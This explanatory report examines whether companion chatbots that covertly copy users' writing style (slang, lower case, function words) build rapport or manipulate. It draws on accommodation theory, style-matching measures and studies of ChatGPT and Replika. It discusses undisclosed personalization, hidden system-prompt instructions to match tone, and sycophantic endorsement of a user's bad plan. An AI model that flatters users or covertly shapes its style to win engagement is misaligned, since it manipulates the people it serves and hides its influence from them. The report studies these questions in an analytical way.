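# Companion chatbots that copy how their users write: rapport, manipulation and perceived intent

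## Speech convergence, the theory behind it, and companion chatbots

Someone might install a companion chatbot, a program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and write to it as they would text a friend, in lower case, without full stops, and with "lol" or "ngl" in every other message. At first, the chatbot would reply in whole sentences with capital letters. Within a few days, it would drop both and start using "ngl", though the user never asked for the change and received no notice of it from the app.

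People constantly drift towards each other's way of speaking, mostly without knowing it, and this usually makes them like each other better. It can also be a ploy, as when a seller puts on a customer's accent, and listeners tell the two apart partly by guessing at the motive. That guess is harder to make with a chatbot. It is unclear whether the change in its writing is a form of rapport or manipulation, and whether the answer depends on what the chatbot does, why it does it, or what the user takes it to mean. Language models, which generate a chatbot's text, often match a conversation's style more closely than people do. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) found this in tests, reported in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found it in real conversations with ChatGPT.

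### Communication accommodation theory

Much of the research on how people adjust their speech draws on communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began in the 1970s. In *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech* (1979), Giles argued that sociolinguists had shown when and how people change the way they talk, but had explained it mainly by norms and rules, which made the speaker look like a "sociolinguistic automaton". He wanted the explanation to include people's moods, motives and loyalties as well. The theory at first covered only speech. Giles and his colleagues gave it its present name in 1987, and *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) describes how it grew from there into an account of communication in general.

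The theory's basic term is convergence, a shift in a speaker's style towards that of the other person. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, a chapter in the handbook that Giles edited in 2016, opens with a woman who for a time could not speak above a whisper and was surprised when other people whispered back. Researchers have recorded convergence in speech rate, pauses, accent, length of turn and posture, among other things. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991), cite a fine-grained example from an analysis of John Dean's testimony at the Watergate hearings. Dean's choice of common or rare words, a rough gauge of formality, moved towards that of whichever senator was questioning him.

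Divergence is the opposite shift, away from the other person. In a language laboratory experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles, a very English-sounding voice asked people learning Welsh why they bothered with "a dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in reply. Some added Welsh words, and one woman said nothing for a while and then quietly conjugated a rude Welsh verb into the microphone. Maintenance means keeping one's usual style whatever the other person does. In Montreal, Bourhis had a woman ask bilingual pedestrians for directions in French, and nearly half of the English speakers answered in English.

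Convergence can be full or partial. Someone who speaks 50 words a minute may speed up to 100 to match a conversation partner, or only to 75. Convergence can also be upward, towards a more prestigious way of speaking, or downward, towards a less prestigious one. A chatbot that drops its capitals and picks up slang is converging downward. A speaker can also converge on one feature while diverging on another. In a study by Frances Bilous and Robert Krauss, women talking with men moved closer to the men in utterance length but further from them in how much they laughed. Convergence therefore has to be assessed separately for each feature, such as slang or sentence length.

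The theory gives two motives for people adjusting their speech, and a speaker can have both at once. One is social. People want approval, and they want to keep a good sense of who they are and which groups they belong to. The theory draws here on an older finding that people tend to like those who resemble them. If so, becoming more similar makes a speaker more likeable, and those who need approval most should converge most. Michael Natale found roughly this in the 1970s, when speakers who scored high on a test of the need for approval moved further towards their partner's loudness and length of pause. The wish for a distinct identity leads speakers to diverge instead, which accounts for the Welsh learners.

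The other motive is to be understood. A shared style makes each speaker more predictable to the other and saves the listener effort. Divergence can also help. Someone may slow down to get an overly fast talker to speak at a manageable speed, and therapists sometimes say less to encourage their patients to talk more.

The theory allows for convergence with selfish motives. Van den Berg found that salespeople in Taiwan converged on their customers more than the customers did on them, which Giles and colleagues attributed to the customers' economic power. They also conceded that practical goals sometimes explain convergence better than a wish for approval does, and the handbook chapter notes that a speaker may accommodate in order to exploit the listener. The idea that convergence can serve commercial ends was therefore in this literature before any chatbot could put it into practice.

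More convergence also doesn't always please listeners. Giles and Philip Smith found in 1979 that listeners liked a speaker who matched them on content and speed, but felt patronised by one who matched their pronunciation as well. The theory's term for this is overaccommodation, meaning adjustment that the listener feels goes further than the conversation needs. Because it depends on the listener's judgment, measuring the speech alone cannot establish it. *The “Dark Side” of CAT*, another chapter in Giles's handbook, gives the example of a younger person calling an older one "dear", which a frail and dependent listener may find caring and an active one may find condescending.

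### Behaviour, motive and perception

The example of "dear" shows the difference between what a speaker does and how it comes across. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire (1982) made this distinction systematic in *Psychological and linguistic parameters of speech accomodation theory*, after studies in which the two differed without any participant noticing.

In recorded conversations between people of unequal status, the higher-status speakers slowed down and let their accents become less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Any outside measurement would show their speech diverging, but both sides believed they were converging. Each speaker was adjusting to a stereotype of how the other sort of person talks, and because the two had sounded fairly similar to begin with, each overshot the way the other actually spoke.

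This led to a distinction between linguistic accommodation, which is how a speaker actually speaks, and psychological accommodation, which is whether the speaker is trying to draw closer or keep a distance. Thakerar and colleagues then divided linguistic accommodation into shifts that an observer can measure and shifts that the people in the conversation believe are happening. The behaviour, the motive and the perception therefore need to be kept separate.

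People's perception of how someone speaks can change even when the speech does not. In an experiment that Giles described in 1979, 73 people heard the same recording of a man with a lisp reading a poem. Some of them learned that the reader was a Dr Henderson, who was down the hall and would shortly come in to discuss their reactions. Those people heard less of a lisp than the others did, and thought his voice sounded more like their own.

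Mocking imitation is the clearest case in which a speaker's language, his motive and the listener's perception of that motive can all differ. A boy who repeats a classmate's sentence in the classmate's own accent has converged linguistically, perhaps perfectly, but he has diverged psychologically because his motive is to deride. The classmate may hear the mockery or mistake the imitation for friendliness. Gallois and colleagues include mockery of the listener's accent among the explanations a listener can give for a speaker's convergence. A listener can also believe this of someone who meant no mockery, and a transcript would look the same in all of these cases.

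Convergence can also be misread when no mockery is involved. In the 1970s Giles and Bourhis studied West Indian immigrants in a British city who thought they were converging on the speech of their white neighbours. The immigrants were right, since listeners could not tell their voices from those of local whites. But the neighbours heard a working-class city dialect that they were trying to lose themselves, rather than a move towards them.

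Researchers can use chat logs to study how a chatbot behaves, and they can ask users how they perceive it. Its motive is harder to study because a program may not have motives, and if only the company behind it does, that company may never have decided whether the chatbot should copy details such as a user's lower-case letters. Researchers can still study perceived intent, the motive that a listener infers whether or not the speaker has it, because users do infer motives in a machine. Studies of human listeners suggest that this inference changes how they judge the speaker.

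### What style matching is, and what it is not

Style matching here means that a chatbot's writing becomes more like the user's in its function words (small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions), vocabulary, slang, tone and message length. This is separate from agreeing with what the user says, but the two are easy to confuse because a companion may do both in the same reply.

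A chatbot can closely match a user's writing style while opposing the user's plan. For example, a user might write "ugh my boss is the worst, im quitting tmrw lol", and the chatbot might reply "oof ok but maybe sleep on it first, u need the rent money".

A chatbot can mirror a user's emotions with or without matching their writing style. For example, the reply "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you are so angry" reflects the user's mood but has standard spelling and full punctuation. Engineers have built systems specifically for emotional mirroring. The handbook chapter describes one called Gracie, a spoken dialogue system that estimated a user's emotional state from their voice and answered in a fitting emotional tone.

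The reply "Resigning tomorrow is an excellent decision" endorses a plan that may be a bad one, without copying the user's style or dwelling on their mood. The endorsement is sycophancy if it comes from a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A researcher who wants to know how style matching affects users has to vary the style while holding agreement and emotional tone steady. Otherwise, any effect could come from a change in agreement or tone.

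A fixed persona is harder to spot, because in a single conversation it can look just like style matching. For example, a company may write its companion as a laconic nineteen-year-old who never uses capitals. If a user never uses capitals either, their styles will look alike even though the chatbot has not adjusted to the user. Trying the companion with someone who capitalizes normally will show the difference, because it will start to use capitals if it is matching and stay in lower case if it has a fixed persona.

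It also matters who chose the style. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) borrow the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar's distinction between customization, where users pick the features that suit them, and personalization, where the system adapts to users who may not know it is doing so. A user who selects "casual" from a settings menu has customized the companion. The user at the start of this section did not, and if that user also failed to notice the change, the style matching was fully covert, neither disclosed nor noticed. Other users may notice a change that nobody disclosed, or scroll past a disclosure and never notice the change. Giles and Gardikiotis think that how open the system is about adapting is likely to affect how people respond to it. They cite work by Sundar and Sampada Marathe in which people with more digital experience preferred customization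 and people with less preferred personalization.

### Two ways to measure it

Researchers put numbers on all this in two main ways, and the two answer different questions.

The language style matching score, or LSM, measures how similar two people's rates of function words are. Function words suit the purpose because people use them with little awareness and need them whatever the topic. For one category of words, such as pronouns, let p1 be the percentage of the first writer's words that fall into the category and p2 the percentage for the second. Then:

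LSM = 1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2)

The score is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one writer uses the category. Researchers add a small constant, commonly 0.0001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when neither writer uses the category.

If pronouns make up 12% of a user's words and 9% of the chatbot's, the difference is 3 and the sum is 21, so the score for pronouns is 1 − 3/21, or 0.86. If the figures for articles are 4% and 7%, the difference is again 3, but the sum is only 11, so the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. The same difference lowers the score more in a rarer category. The overall score is the mean across categories, which is 0.79 for these two.

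That figure measures how alike two writers' styles are, not how they came to be alike. If a user and a chatbot both use articles for 7% of their words from the first message to the last, their score for articles is a perfect 1, even though neither has changed how they write. They may write alike because they are discussing the same sort of thing, because the companion's persona happens to match the user's style, or because the user tried several companions and kept the one that sounded familiar. The formula also gives the same score if p1 and p2 are swapped, so when two writers do grow more alike, a rising score cannot show which of them changed.

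A chatbot can also converge with its user and still leave the pair with a low score. If the user's pronoun rate is 12% and the chatbot's climbs from 4% to 6%, the chatbot has converged, but the pair's score has only risen from 0.50 to 0.67, which is lower than that of many pairs who never adjusted to each other.

To catch the adjustment itself, researchers ask whether a feature in one person's message makes the same feature more likely in the reply:

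convergence = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has it)

The first term is the probability that a reply contains the feature given that the message before it did, and the second is the probability for replies in general. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Michael Gamon and Susan Dumais used a score of this kind in *Mark My Words!* (2011) to measure convergence between Twitter users, and found convergence on a wide range of features.

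For example, a chatbot uses a negation, such as "not" or "never", in 50% of all its replies but in 71% of its replies to messages that contain one. Its convergence score for negations is 0.71 − 0.50, or 0.21. If it used negations in half of its replies regardless of what the user had just written, the score would be 0, even if the user also used them in half of all messages.

The score's second term covers all replies, including those the first term picks out, and this overlap shrinks the result. Suppose 40% of the user's messages contain a negation. For the overall rate to be 50%, the chatbot must use a negation in 36% of its replies to the other messages. Its rate is therefore 35 percentage points higher when the user's message contains a negation, and the score of 0.21 is that difference multiplied by the 60% of messages without one. The same difference produces a lower score when more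 of a user's messages contain the feature.

This makes the measure useless for the lower-case user, who is the extreme case. If every message is in lower case, the replies to lower-case messages are simply all the replies, so the score is exactly 0 however much the chatbot has changed its habits. Detecting that change requires comparing the chatbot's later replies with its earlier ones, or with what it writes to other people.

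Content can also affect the score. A user who writes "I don't want to go" may get the answer "You don't have to", where the second negation comes more from the subject than from matching the user's style. A positive score is therefore good evidence that replies depend on messages, but weaker evidence of why they do.

### Companion chatbots and their users

In this report, a companion chatbot is any chatbot that someone offers or uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI, for instance, sell companions with names and personalities for users to talk to over weeks or months. Other people make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT by confiding in it. According to research that Giles and Gardikiotis cite, people come to trust such programs and disclose things to them, though without the intimacy of human friendship.

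The length of these relationships matters for style matching because convergence between people can increase over time. Jennifer Pardo and colleagues recorded male college roommates, who began as strangers, over an academic year. Their speech grew more alike, and the similarity persisted across breaks when they were apart. Laboratory studies of a single short conversation, whether between people or with a chatbot, would not capture this gradual change.

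Users of companion chatbots are hard to count. A general assistant's user total does not separate people who want company from those who want help with a spreadsheet, and sign-ups for a dedicated app include many people who tried it only once. Surveys give better estimates for the groups they cover. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 and reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

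## How much chatbots copy their users' style, and why

Chatbots match some features of their users' writing more than people match each other's, and hardly match other features. Most measurements come from general assistants such as ChatGPT, and far fewer from companion apps.

### ChatGPT in eight languages

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. For *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Terra Blevins took up to 5,000 of these conversations in each of eight languages, with two to ten exchanges apiece. Blevins applied the convergence score described earlier to both ChatGPT's replies to users and users' replies to ChatGPT. For comparison, Blevins also scored two English collections of conversations between people, DailyDialog (everyday dialogues) and Ubuntu (technical support chats).

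The features were nine categories of function words and, separately, 100 common nouns. Where possible, Blevins kept only nouns that have synonyms, so that repeating the other person's noun was to some extent a choice. These are the average scores in English, with negations (one of the nine categories) also shown on their own:

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
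| ChatGPT, to its user | 0.068 | 0.442 | 0.213 |
| The user, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.005 |
| People asking for help in Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| People giving help in Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.011 |

The 0.068 means that when a user's message contained a given kind of function word, ChatGPT was on average about 7 percentage points more likely than usual to use that kind too. For nouns, the figure was 44 points. Users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other, so only ChatGPT's behavior was unusual. This is overconvergence, which means convergence measured above the rate between humans. Unlike overaccommodation, it does not depend on how the listener feels.

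ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. Its average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, roughly two to three times the users' average in each language. The high Italian average is less striking because the word list for Italian covered only five of the nine categories, and one of them, quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"), scored very high. Both human comparisons were in English, so for the other languages we know only that ChatGPT converged more than its users.

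ChatGPT's convergence did not rise consistently over a conversation. Blevins fitted 32 trend lines, covering function words and nouns for both chatbot and user in each language. Ten had statistically significant slopes, some rising and some falling. In Russian, both sides converged slightly more on function words with each turn, and in Portuguese both converged slightly less. Blevins notes that two writers can still grow more alike when the rate of convergence is steady, because the adjustments can add up. But the longest of these conversations had ten exchanges, far fewer than a user would have with a companion over months.

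The noun score needs the most caution. The common English nouns included "file", "function" and "error", and anyone who answers a question about an error in a file will probably write "file", whatever their style. The people giving help in Ubuntu also answered questions and scored only 0.103, but the ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text, which gave each reply more room to repeat a noun. Length can also inflate the function-word scores. A long message is more likely than a short one to contain a negation, so if long messages draw long replies, those replies will contain more negations even without any style matching.

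The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and people were using them as general assistants. The figures therefore shouldn't be applied to current companion chatbots, although neither fact makes the results wrong.

### Newer models, and slang

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o, in 1,319 English conversations from WildChat. They compared the function-word rates in each reply with those in the user message just before it and those in a random message from another conversation. If the reply is more similar to its own user's message, the extra similarity is a sign of matching.

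The average gap was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for users. These numbers are on a different scale from those in the table above, so their similarity is a coincidence. In both studies, though, the model adapted nearly twice as much as the user. Chen and colleagues did not match the random messages by subject, so some of the gap probably comes from users and GPT-4o writing about the same thing. The gap for users, for instance, was 0.055 in conversations about coding and only 0.018 in those that fitted none of the researchers' topics.

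GPT-4o's gap was largest in its first reply, at 0.171, then fell and held steady over the next ten replies. Users changed more gradually, mainly in how often they wrote "I" and "you". If a chatbot does most of its adapting in the first reply, its user never sees it write any other way, so there is no change to notice.

This kind of matching does not always happen. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, also found that the AI adjusted more than the user did. Yet the two sides' language diverged in about 57% of conversations, even though their meaning converged in about 77%.

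Unlike the work above, *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at slang or casual writing. The researchers used rules to rewrite the same requests in informal English, in British spelling and in several dialects, and checked whether the replies changed to match. They used a ratio that is 1 if the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the versions themselves do, and 0 if the replies do not differ at all.

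In an October 2026 test, five commercial chatbots received 100 requests without special instructions. For informal English, the ratio measuring how much they copied the user's style was 0.053 for GPT-5.3-chat, 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 0.012 and 0.037 for the other three. The chatbots copied more of the British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) and Nigerian Pidgin (0.116 to 0.502), but almost none of the African American English.

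This is compatible with the finding that chatbots overconverge, because the two results concern different features. Kou and colleagues applied function-word measures to replies from an openly downloadable model, and the scores barely differed between the standard version of a request and the other versions. A chatbot can therefore overconverge on pronouns and negations while answering everybody in standard English.

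These results suggest that a current assistant with no special instructions would begin with capitals and full stops, even when replying to the user who writes "ngl" in lower case. Kou and colleagues tested only single requests, so a long run of lower-case messages might still change the assistant's style. If that isn't the cause, a companion that drops its capitals is probably doing so because of something its developer added.

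### What companion chatbots copy

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of companion chatbots cited here, is about mood. The researchers collected screenshots of chats that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used an AI model to transcribe the screenshots and kept 17,822 chats in which the user expressed at least one strong emotion. A classifier then scored every message for anger, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, sadness and surprise.

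The chatbots' messages tracked their users' moods. Chu and colleagues compared the emotional course of each user's messages with that of the chatbot they were talking to and with those of chatbots from other conversations. Users' messages were closer to those of their own chatbot by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large difference. From one message to the next, the main emotion in the chatbot's message tended to match the main emotion in the user's, and this held for all eight emotions. The link was modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 0.23 after a user's message expressed a strong emotion.

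The chatbots also mirrored emotions selectively. They expressed more love and optimism than their users and less anger and disgust, and a sad message tended to get a more optimistic reply.

Chu and colleagues also report that the chatbots did not match linguistic style, but their main test cannot establish this. They tested whether a chatbot's function words matched the user's more closely after an emotional outburst than at other times, and found no difference. A chatbot that always matched its user closely would produce the same result, and Chen and colleagues found such steady matching in GPT-4o after its first reply. The vocabulary is better evidence. In emotional messages, users' most distinctive words included swear words, while the chatbots' were role-play stage directions like "smiles", "laughs" and "nods". At least in these chats, the companions didn't copy their users' swearing.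 People tend to post the chats they find most striking, though, so ordinary conversations may differ.

Rocha (2025), in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, studied posts in a 79,000-member Reddit community of Replika users and gives direct examples of a companion copying how someone types. One Replika stretches words as its user does ("yesssss"), writes "omg i cant handle this" without the apostrophe, and switches to capitals for emphasis. Screenshots like these show that the copying happens, but not how often.

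They also help explain why a company might want it. Users in the community felt a Replika was most real when its writing was least standard, and they took slang, typos, exaggeration and loose sentences as signs of humanness. Formal writing made it seem less real. In one exchange about heartbreak, a user told their Replika that they hated its creators. The reply switched to a more corporate tone, and the user attributed it to Luka, Replika's maker, but still regarded the rest of the conversation as the companion's own words. A companion that writes like its user may therefore seem more independent of its maker than it is.

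### How a chatbot comes to match its user

A chatbot can write like its user because of how it predicts text, its training on people's preferences, instructions in its system prompt, information the app stores, or a component built to match users' style. A companion chatbot may combine several of these, and the replies could look the same whichever causes the matching. These causes differ in whether anyone intended the matching and whether users could know about it.

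A language model writes a reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing each from probabilities based on the conversation so far. It learned those probabilities in pretraining from a vast number of documents, many of them by a single author in a consistent style. After several lines in lower case with no full stops, another line like that is therefore likely. The conversation includes the user's messages, so their style can affect the reply without anyone asking for it.

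Blevins and colleagues suggest this explanation for the overconvergence they found in 16 open models. They took human dialogues from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, gave each model the opening turns, and had it write one speaker's remaining lines. They could then compare each of the model's lines with what the person had said at that point, and with a random line from elsewhere in the collection.

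Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 comparisons. In 44 of them, the model matched the previous speaker's function words better than random lines did. In 30, it matched the length of the previous line more closely than the human speakers had, and in 38 it reused more of that line's words than they had.

The models' pattern of convergence across word categories differed from people's. On DailyDialog, the pretrained models overconverged on quantifiers, conjunctions and adverbs but converged about as much as people did on other categories. Some of the differences had little to do with adapting to the previous line. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous line contained one. Only 27% of the previous lines did, and the language style matching formula counts two lines with no quantifiers as a perfect match, so a model that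 rarely uses quantifiers will look well matched. By contrast, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model appeared to underconverge because in 47% of its lines it used more conjunctions than the person had at that point in the conversation.

Other results fit the prediction account better. Models that had only been pretrained generally converged more than those further trained as assistants. The models also tended to keep to the style of the speaker whose part they were playing, as a good continuation of a script would. This suggests that a companion's persona, which is also part of the text it continues, can limit how much it copies the user's style. Blevins and colleagues offer the prediction account as a hypothesis and contrast it with human accommodation, which serves social goals that a language model does not have.

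A chatbot can match its users' style as a result of predicting text, without the company deciding that it should. The company may not know how much the chatbot does this, in which case it has nothing specific to tell users, and they would have to notice the matching on their own.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example replies and then on preferences. To train on preferences, they collect pairs of replies to the same message, have people or another model choose the better one, and adjust the model so that replies like the chosen ones become more likely. If the people choosing prefer replies that sound like themselves, the model could learn to match its users even though the developers only asked for good replies.

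Kou and colleagues found that this training has the opposite effect on informal writing. They followed ten families of open models through each stage, and preference training reduced the matching of informal English in all ten. In one family, Zephyr, the ratio was 0.42 after pretraining, 0.03 after training on example replies and 0.01 after preference training. Formal requests still got more formal replies. In terms of accommodation theory, the training preserved upward convergence but removed most downward convergence, such as picking up slang.

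Developers could train a model to match its users' style, but the right amount is hard to achieve. Kou and colleagues retrained a small model with extra pairs of replies in which the better reply used the user's dialect. Nothing changed until those pairs made up a third of the preference data, and then the model overshot. In one run, its replies in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, had more than nine times the user's rate of dialect features. The model also used some dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. Adding pairs that penalised exaggeration largely fixed both problems, but the model still used far fewer features of African American English than its users did.

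Training for a companion app may reward different things from training for a general assistant. According to Rocha, Replika's developers trained it on human feedback, and it uses users' reactions to identify which sessions went well. If users react well to slang and typos because they seem human, that feedback could encourage the casual writing that training removes from other chatbots. This is plausible, but it is a guess because Rocha did not have the training data. If so, the company intends to please its users, and style matching is a by-product. Users may know that they are giving feedback without knowing what the model learns from it.

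The intention is much clearer when the instruction to copy is in a system prompt, the set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and that the model receives every time it writes a reply. If the prompt includes a line such as "match the user's tone", someone chose to put it there. In April 2025, users got ChatGPT to reveal OpenAI's system prompt for GPT-4o, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and try to match how they were speaking. The app did not normally show this prompt, so most users would have had no way of knowing about it.

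A general instruction of this kind may have little effect by itself. Kou and colleagues gave the open model OLMo-2-7B the instruction "Match the user's style and register". Its ratio for British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104, but its ratio for African American English rose only from 0.001 to 0.003. When the instruction instead named African American English and asked for a reply in it, the model used the dialect's features at more than half the rate found in authentic text. Larger commercial models may respond better to the general instruction, but this test did not include them.

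Memory can carry a style from one conversation to the next. A language model does not retain a conversation once it is over, so the app saves notes or old messages and adds some of them to the model's input in the next one. A note that the user likes short, jokey replies works like a line in the system prompt. If the app adds an old exchange full of "lol", the model predicts a reply to fit it, as if the exchange had just taken place. This could explain why a companion changes over several days, a change that the studies of single conversations could not detect.

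Companies add memory so that a companion will remember details such as a user's job or sister, and any effect on its style may be incidental. Rocha notes that Replika's memories are editable and that its texts pick up a user's patterns of speech the more they interact. Users can therefore see some of what the app has stored, but they would not learn from a list of facts about their lives that it was also copying their punctuation.

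Developers can also build a component whose only job is to adapt the chatbot's style. The one in *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) counted the function words in a user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as to be casual and friendly. Participants did not know this was happening. According to *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025), developers usually build such systems because they believe that matching users' style will win users' warmth, trust and engagement.

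A company may also be open about wanting its chatbot to resemble the user. Replika grew out of a chatbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had trained on a dead friend's text messages so that it would talk like him. Her company, Luka, then offered people a replica of themselves under the slogan "the AI app that becomes you", so anyone who signed up then had been told to expect some imitation. The company later changed the slogan to "the AI companion who cares", which doesn't suggest imitation.

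## The view that style matching is ordinary rapport

On one view, a companion chatbot that picks up its user's style is only doing what people do in any friendly conversation. People often adopt each other's phrasing without mentioning it, and nobody accuses a friend of manipulation for starting to say "ngl". A rule that companions must keep one fixed style, or flag every borrowed word, would hold them to a standard people don't apply to each other.

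If style matching is ordinary rapport, its secrecy also looks less suspicious. *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues, 2011) reports that neither speakers nor trained observers notice when speakers' function words match. Much of the matching in ordinary conversation is therefore covert. Anyone who objects to a chatbot's matching simply because it is covert has to explain why the objection doesn't also apply to a friend who does the same.

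Giles reports in the handbook chapter that listeners often find speakers impolite or even hostile when they don't adapt their style to the listener's. Giles and colleagues describe doctors whose jargon and vague statements can leave patients less sure of their condition, which gives the doctors more control. A companion that answered "my dog died :(" with three formal paragraphs would strike most people as cold. Some users will also ask the companion to change its style, perhaps to write less formally, and by adapting it does what they asked.

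Adapting to how someone writes can also help them understand the reply, but this is true of only some of what a companion copies. Short sentences and plain words may help a user who writes that way because English is their second language. Dropping capitals does not make a reply easier to follow, and someone who types "tmrw" can read "tomorrow". For slang, typos and punctuation, the main argument for matching is that people like it.

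### Copied gestures and liking

The best-known evidence for that claim is about gestures. Chartrand and Bargh (1999), in *The Chameleon Effect*, had 35 students describe photographs with one stranger and then another. Both strangers were the researchers' assistants, and one kept rubbing their face while the other kept shaking a foot. The students rubbed their faces more with the first and shook their feet more with the second, but none of them mentioned either habit when the researchers asked what they had noticed. They copied unsmiling assistants about as much as smiling ones.

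Chartrand and Bargh concluded that seeing a behaviour makes people more likely to do it themselves, even if they have no wish to be liked. This weakens the contrast Blevins and colleagues drew between people and language models, since some human copying may not serve a social goal either.

In a second experiment, a research assistant copied the posture and mannerisms of 37 students during a 15-minute session and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with 35 others. On nine-point scales, the students she copied rated her more likable (6.62 against 5.91) and thought the session had gone more smoothly (6.76 against 6.02). Since the researchers decided when she would copy, the difference can't be due to people copying those who already like them.

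The assistant in this experiment was more like a chatbot following an instruction in its system prompt than a friend. She copied the students because the researchers had told her to, and she avoided eye contact throughout. The result suggests that copying can please people even without affection. This supports the claim that a chatbot's matching could be pleasant, but the experiment is an awkward example of ordinary rapport, because the students warmed to someone who was secretly following instructions.

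Later studies have not consistently confirmed these findings. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research, in which Förster and colleagues (2022) found that people copied smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing. In the original research, the result for foot shaking fell just short of statistical significance. People may return a smile out of politeness, so copied smiles are weaker evidence of automatic copying than copied foot shaking or face rubbing would have been.

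That replication was about whether people copy each other. Majka, White and colleagues, in *The affiliative consequences of same-race and cross-race mimicry*, note that few studies have replicated the classic finding that copying people makes them like the person who does it. Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, review studies that did find benefits, including one of corporate interviews in the United States. When the interviewer copied interviewees' gestures, the interviewees answered faster and made a better impression. But research assistants in such studies always know whether they are copying, and they may smile more or sound warmer without meaning to when they are.

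A computer-generated character avoids this problem, because a program can copy a person's head movements while keeping everything else the same. Wicher and colleagues count seven studies that used virtual characters or robots. Three found benefits, two had mixed results and two found no benefit. In one of them, Hale and Hamilton found a marginal increase in rapport in their first experiment, but no effect in a second whose methods and analysis they had registered in advance. The characters may have been too crude to build rapport. Wicher and colleagues also raise the possibility that many face-to-face results were false positives.

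Another experiment in their review suggests that people may enjoy getting a response more than being copied. Catmur and Heyes asked people to lift a hand or a foot while watching a hand on a screen. For some participants, the hand on the screen rose every time they moved, and for others only half the time. Those who always got a response enjoyed the task more and felt closer to other people, and it made no difference whether their own movement matched the one on the screen. If conversation works the same way, a chatbot that answers every message promptly already provides most of what people enjoy, and copying their style would add little.

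### Matching words on dates and in couples

Research on language style matching is closer to what a chatbot does, because it concerns words. Ireland and colleagues transcribed 40 four-minute speed dates between students at Northwestern University and scored how closely each pair matched in their use of nine categories of function words. Within a day, the students said whether they wanted to see each other again. Both said yes in 33.3% of the pairs with scores above the median and in 9.1% of the rest. One pair who chatted about their home towns scored 0.77, and both wanted to meet again. Another pair scored 0.54 in a conversation that stalled over football, which the woman said she'd had enough of, and at least one of them did not want a second meeting.

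The odds of mutual interest roughly tripled with each one-standard-deviation increase in the score. But the percentages work out to 6 of 18 pairs and 2 of 22, so the finding depends on only eight pairs who liked each other.

In a second, larger study, Ireland and colleagues collected ten days of instant messages from 86 couples who had been together for a little over a year on average. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with style-matching scores above the median were still dating, compared with 53.5% of the others.

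These results are roughly what the rapport view would predict, but they do not fit the usual explanation that matching works by making people feel alike. The daters' scores were almost unrelated to how similar they felt to each other (a correlation of 0.06), and the couples' scores were almost unrelated to how satisfied they were with the relationship (0.11). Ireland and colleagues suggest that matching reflects how engaged two people are in the conversation, which is largely separate from how alike or satisfied they feel.

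The studies also can't show that matching caused the attraction. A woman who is tired of hearing about football may give short, flat answers, which would change her rates of function words. Her lack of interest would then have caused the low score. Ireland and colleagues acknowledge that their data are correlational and suspect that engagement and matching increase each other. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the possibility that the two people were similar before they met.

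Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found that people match each other's language style even when a conversation goes badly. They paired students in private internet chat rooms, 130 in one experiment and 32 in another, and analysed transcripts of President Nixon talking with three of his aides on the Watergate tapes. Speakers matched each other's style over whole conversations and from one turn to the next, but the amount of matching was unrelated to how good the participants or outside judges thought the interaction had been. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker concluded that matching is a sign of engagement rather than rapport. Two people having a furious argument may also match well, because they are paying close attention to each other.

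Other work does connect matching with getting along. In *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010) studied 324 people in 70 groups who searched for information together, either face to face or by text. According to Ireland and colleagues, groups with more matching were more cohesive. So matching is clearly common between people, but an unreliable sign that they like each other.

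### Therapists and salespeople

The people discussed so far mostly adapt without thinking about it. Others adapt deliberately as part of their job, and most people accept this. In a 1983 study that Chartrand and Bargh cite, Maurer and Tindall found that clients thought counsellors showed more empathy when they copied the clients' body positions. Giles and colleagues mention a travel agent who adjusted her pronunciation to clients of different social classes and levels of education. Few of those clients would have felt wronged if they had found out.

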